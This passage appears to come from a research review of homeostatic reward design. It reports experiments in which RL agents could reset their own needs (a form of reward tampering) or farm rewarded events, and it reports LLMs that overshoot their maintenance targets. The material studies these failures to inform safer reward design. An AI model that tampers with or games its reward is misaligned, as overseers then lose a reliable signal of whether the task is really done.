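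In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used a homeostatic reward to test whether capping the total reward solves the problem by leaving the agent little to gain. The agents were learning DoorKey, a small grid world where they must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns close to 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it uses all 640 steps.

Each agent also has three needs: seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, grows slightly at each step and falls when the agent acts on it. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the agent receives a reward when the drive falls and a penalty when it rises.

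The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Without discounting, the rewards from the needs add up to 0.75 minus the final drive. The final drive can't be negative, so the total never exceeds 0.75. Discounting only subtracts more, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that sets all three needs to zero. An agent still earns at most 0.75 from its needs, however often it resets them, because zero is within the drive's normal range.

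An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75, and solving the task earns more. For example, an agent that resets its needs at the first step and reaches the goal 17 steps later earns 0.75 plus about 0.82 (with γ = 0.99), minus a little for the needs that grow back. Metoyer computed such routes for 200 layouts of each task, and the best route found in each layout earned at least 1.46. The best policy uses the reset once or twice and then solves the task.

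The trained agents almost never did. Metoyer used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each small batch of data. In KeyCorridor, a second task, the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball.

| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
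| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, 2 of 80 runs solved the task with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. With normalisation and no reward for needs, 11 of 20 runs solved it. The homeostatic reward therefore raised the success rate when the agent couldn't tamper with it, but lowered it otherwise.

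### A failure to learn

These agents' actions stayed close to random after training, and they did not press the reset obsessively. They used it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for an agent that chooses among the seven actions at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and they usually wandered until time ran out. Their total reward was around 0.7, less than half the reward from the best routes.

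In most earlier cases of wireheading that Metoyer reviews, tampering was the best policy under the reward, so the outcome depended only on whether the agent found it. Here the reward favoured solving the task, but the agent failed to learn this.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. With the reset available, even a nearly random agent keeps its needs low and collects almost the whole 0.75. The many small rewards for resetting may then keep the agent from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs reached the goal at some point, typically early in training. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before they declined. The other 70 had probably reached the goal by luck, and doing so never changed their behaviour.

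A charge for each reset restored the task, as this comparison with the slower growth rate and normalisation shows:

| Cost per reset | Runs that solved DoorKey | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty per reset reaches about 0.011. A rough calculation suggests why the agents needed a higher penalty before they stopped. A random agent that resets its needs on every seventh step incurs a discounted total of about 14 times the penalty per reset. With a penalty of 0.01, the total is 0.14, so the agent keeps most of the 0.75 it gains from resetting. With a penalty of 0.1, the total is 1.4, so aimless resetting loses reward.

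### The predictions that failed

Over four rounds of experiments, Metoyer registered 94 predictions and tests, some of which concerned the logs of runs that had already finished. Metoyer later grouped them into 23 hypotheses, nine of which failed. Several concern "farming", in which an agent repeats a rewarded event in the world, such as dropping the key and picking it up again.

- **Price.** At a cost of 0.1, Metoyer expected 3 of 20 runs to solve the task, but all 20 did.
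- **A second task.** In KeyCorridor, 4 and 12 of 20 runs should have farmed at the two faster growth rates. None did by the end of training.
- **A formula for temptation.** Lowering γ to 0.95 should have reduced farming to at most 2 of 10 runs, but 7 of 10 farmed, the same as before.
- **Size of the reward.** Farming should have increased with the weight on the homeostatic reward. Without normalisation, no run farmed at any weight.
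- **A learning trap.** If farming took hold because agents discovered it before the goal, starting them near the goal should have reduced it to at most 4 of 20 runs. It left 10.
- **Urgency.** Growing needs should have speeded up learning, but agents with constant needs solved the task slightly sooner.
- **Single payments.** Agents that could earn each reward only once should not have farmed. The measuring rule labelled all ten as farmers, because it also counted agents that had merely failed to learn.
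- **Normalisation.** It should have increased repeated resetting, but every run with the reset used it repeatedly.
- **Decline.** At least 20% of the runs that found the goal and later failed should have partly learned the task first. Only 9% had.

In DoorKey, 18 of 20 runs without the reset ended up farming when needs grew by 1/30 per step. The agents' reward telescopes too, so regrowing needs cancel what an agent gains by relieving them, and repeating a loop can't keep adding reward as it did for the boat. At a slightly faster growth rate, the farming agents' total reward from their needs was negative. A bounded reward removes the incentive to farm, but an agent may still learn to do it.

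The experiments cover two small tasks and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer did not vary the setting that controls how random the agent's actions remain, which could matter a great deal. The calculation that solving yields more reward came after the experiments, but the cap holds for any sequence of events.

Designers can respond by penalising tampering or making it impossible. A penalty was easy to apply in DoorKey because the reset was a separate action that the program could detect. In a real cold store, somebody first has to notice the glass of ice water, for example by comparing the thermometer with a second one that the controller can't reach.

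### Breaches that keep coming back

A store that warms up every other step still satisfies the formula for reactive maintenance. A homeostatic reward is stricter if γ is below 1. Suppose the drive is the number of degrees above 5. If the store warms up to 9 degrees and the agent cools it back to 5 degrees k steps later, the agent loses 4 and then regains 4γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the net loss is 0.04 if the breach lasts one step, 0.38 if it lasts ten and 2.5 if it lasts a hundred. With γ = 1, the net loss is zero however long the breach lasts.

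The agent therefore has a reason to prevent a breach whenever prevention would lose it less reward than the breach. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain an experiment in which animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days because the animals learned to warm up when the signal came. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response.

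On the ninth day the animals got the signal without the ethanol, and their preventive response to this false alarm raised their temperature above normal. Very short breaches also still carry only a small penalty. If preventing a one-step breach lowers the agent's score by more than 0.04, the agent does better to let the store warm up and cool it again. A designer who can't accept any breach therefore needs a rule that scores the agent on the worst moment.

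*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) criticises the original framework for treating homeostasis as an episodic event instead of a continuous goal. In that framework, the internal state doesn't change while the agent is inactive. But a cold store warms up while its controller does nothing, and a model without this kind of drift leaves out much of what maintenance involves.

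### Tests of homeostatic goals

Pihlakas built a set of benchmarks, with early contributions from Joel Pyykkö, to find out whether agents can learn such goals at all. In a grid of 5 by 5 squares, an agent looks for food and, in some versions, water. Three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. The table gives average scores on changing layouts, using the best of several versions of each algorithm:

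| Task | Random actions | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food within a band | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.3 | −92.3 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and water within bands | −181.8 | −182.1 | −184.5 | −184.5 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Share one food source with another agent | −87.5 | −81.8 | −88.9 | −89.0 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

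DQN and the language model GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect at eating as much as possible, so they could find the food. When they had to keep the food level within a band, they did no better than random actions, although simple hand-written rules got a positive score. Training and testing DQN on one fixed layout raised its best score only to −72.9. GPT-4o mini had only one trial per task, so its scores are weak evidence.

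Of these tests, the sharing task comes closest to measuring whether an agent will yield, because it gives points for letting the other agent eat. But the trained agents also failed when they were alone, so their low scores don't show that they were guarding the food.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on the goal alone, with the map removed. At each step, GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku saw the current quantities and the latest reward, and replied with how much to consume. Each model had 10 trials of 100 steps per task. Both largely kept a single quantity near its target despite random changes to it. With two independent quantities, they often succeeded for a while and then consumed far too much of one.

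In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to a quantity that was already 301 above its target. It then added 20, then 25, and by near the end it was adding 325 per step, when the quantity was almost 11,000 too high. In another trial, the model kept both quantities near their targets for 41 steps, but then one began to climb and ended 227 too high. In a third, one quantity was 48 too high, and the model stopped consuming to bring it down. The excess fell to 31, but the model then started adding 5 units per step.

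In a related task, the models had to divide 10 units per step between two goods, each worth less the more they had of it. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first good from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint about balancing improved the results but didn't prevent every failure.

These examples of failure are selected, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give failure rates. In some trials the models succeeded to the end. Both models are small and date from 2024. The failures are still instructive because the models saw their rewards at every step and had plenty of room left in their context window. They usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong, so they fell short even of reactive maintenance.

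Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suggest that the models may fall back on maximising a single quantity without limit, perhaps because their training added up objectives without penalising imbalance. They also suggest that the models may imitate their own recent actions instead of responding to the current state. Imitation seems the simpler explanation for a series such as 15, 20, 25. A general tendency to maximise should also have caused trouble when there was only one quantity, but both models did well in that case.

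Later work supports the idea that a model's own history can override its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a stock-trading simulation. Newer models generally kept to their goal better than older ones. But when the researchers changed the goal in the instructions and left the record of the agent's earlier actions in place, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to pursue the new goal. More explicit instructions helped some models, but not all, resist pressure to drift.

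*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models departed from a reference policy over long conversations and found that the gap levelled off instead of growing. It also found that simple reminders of the goal reduced the gap. A gap that levels off is consistent with the failures in BioBlue. A model that adds 5 units too many at every step has a constant error in its actions, but the excess keeps growing because the quantity accumulates. To maintain such a quantity, the agent must correct its errors, not just stop them from getting larger.
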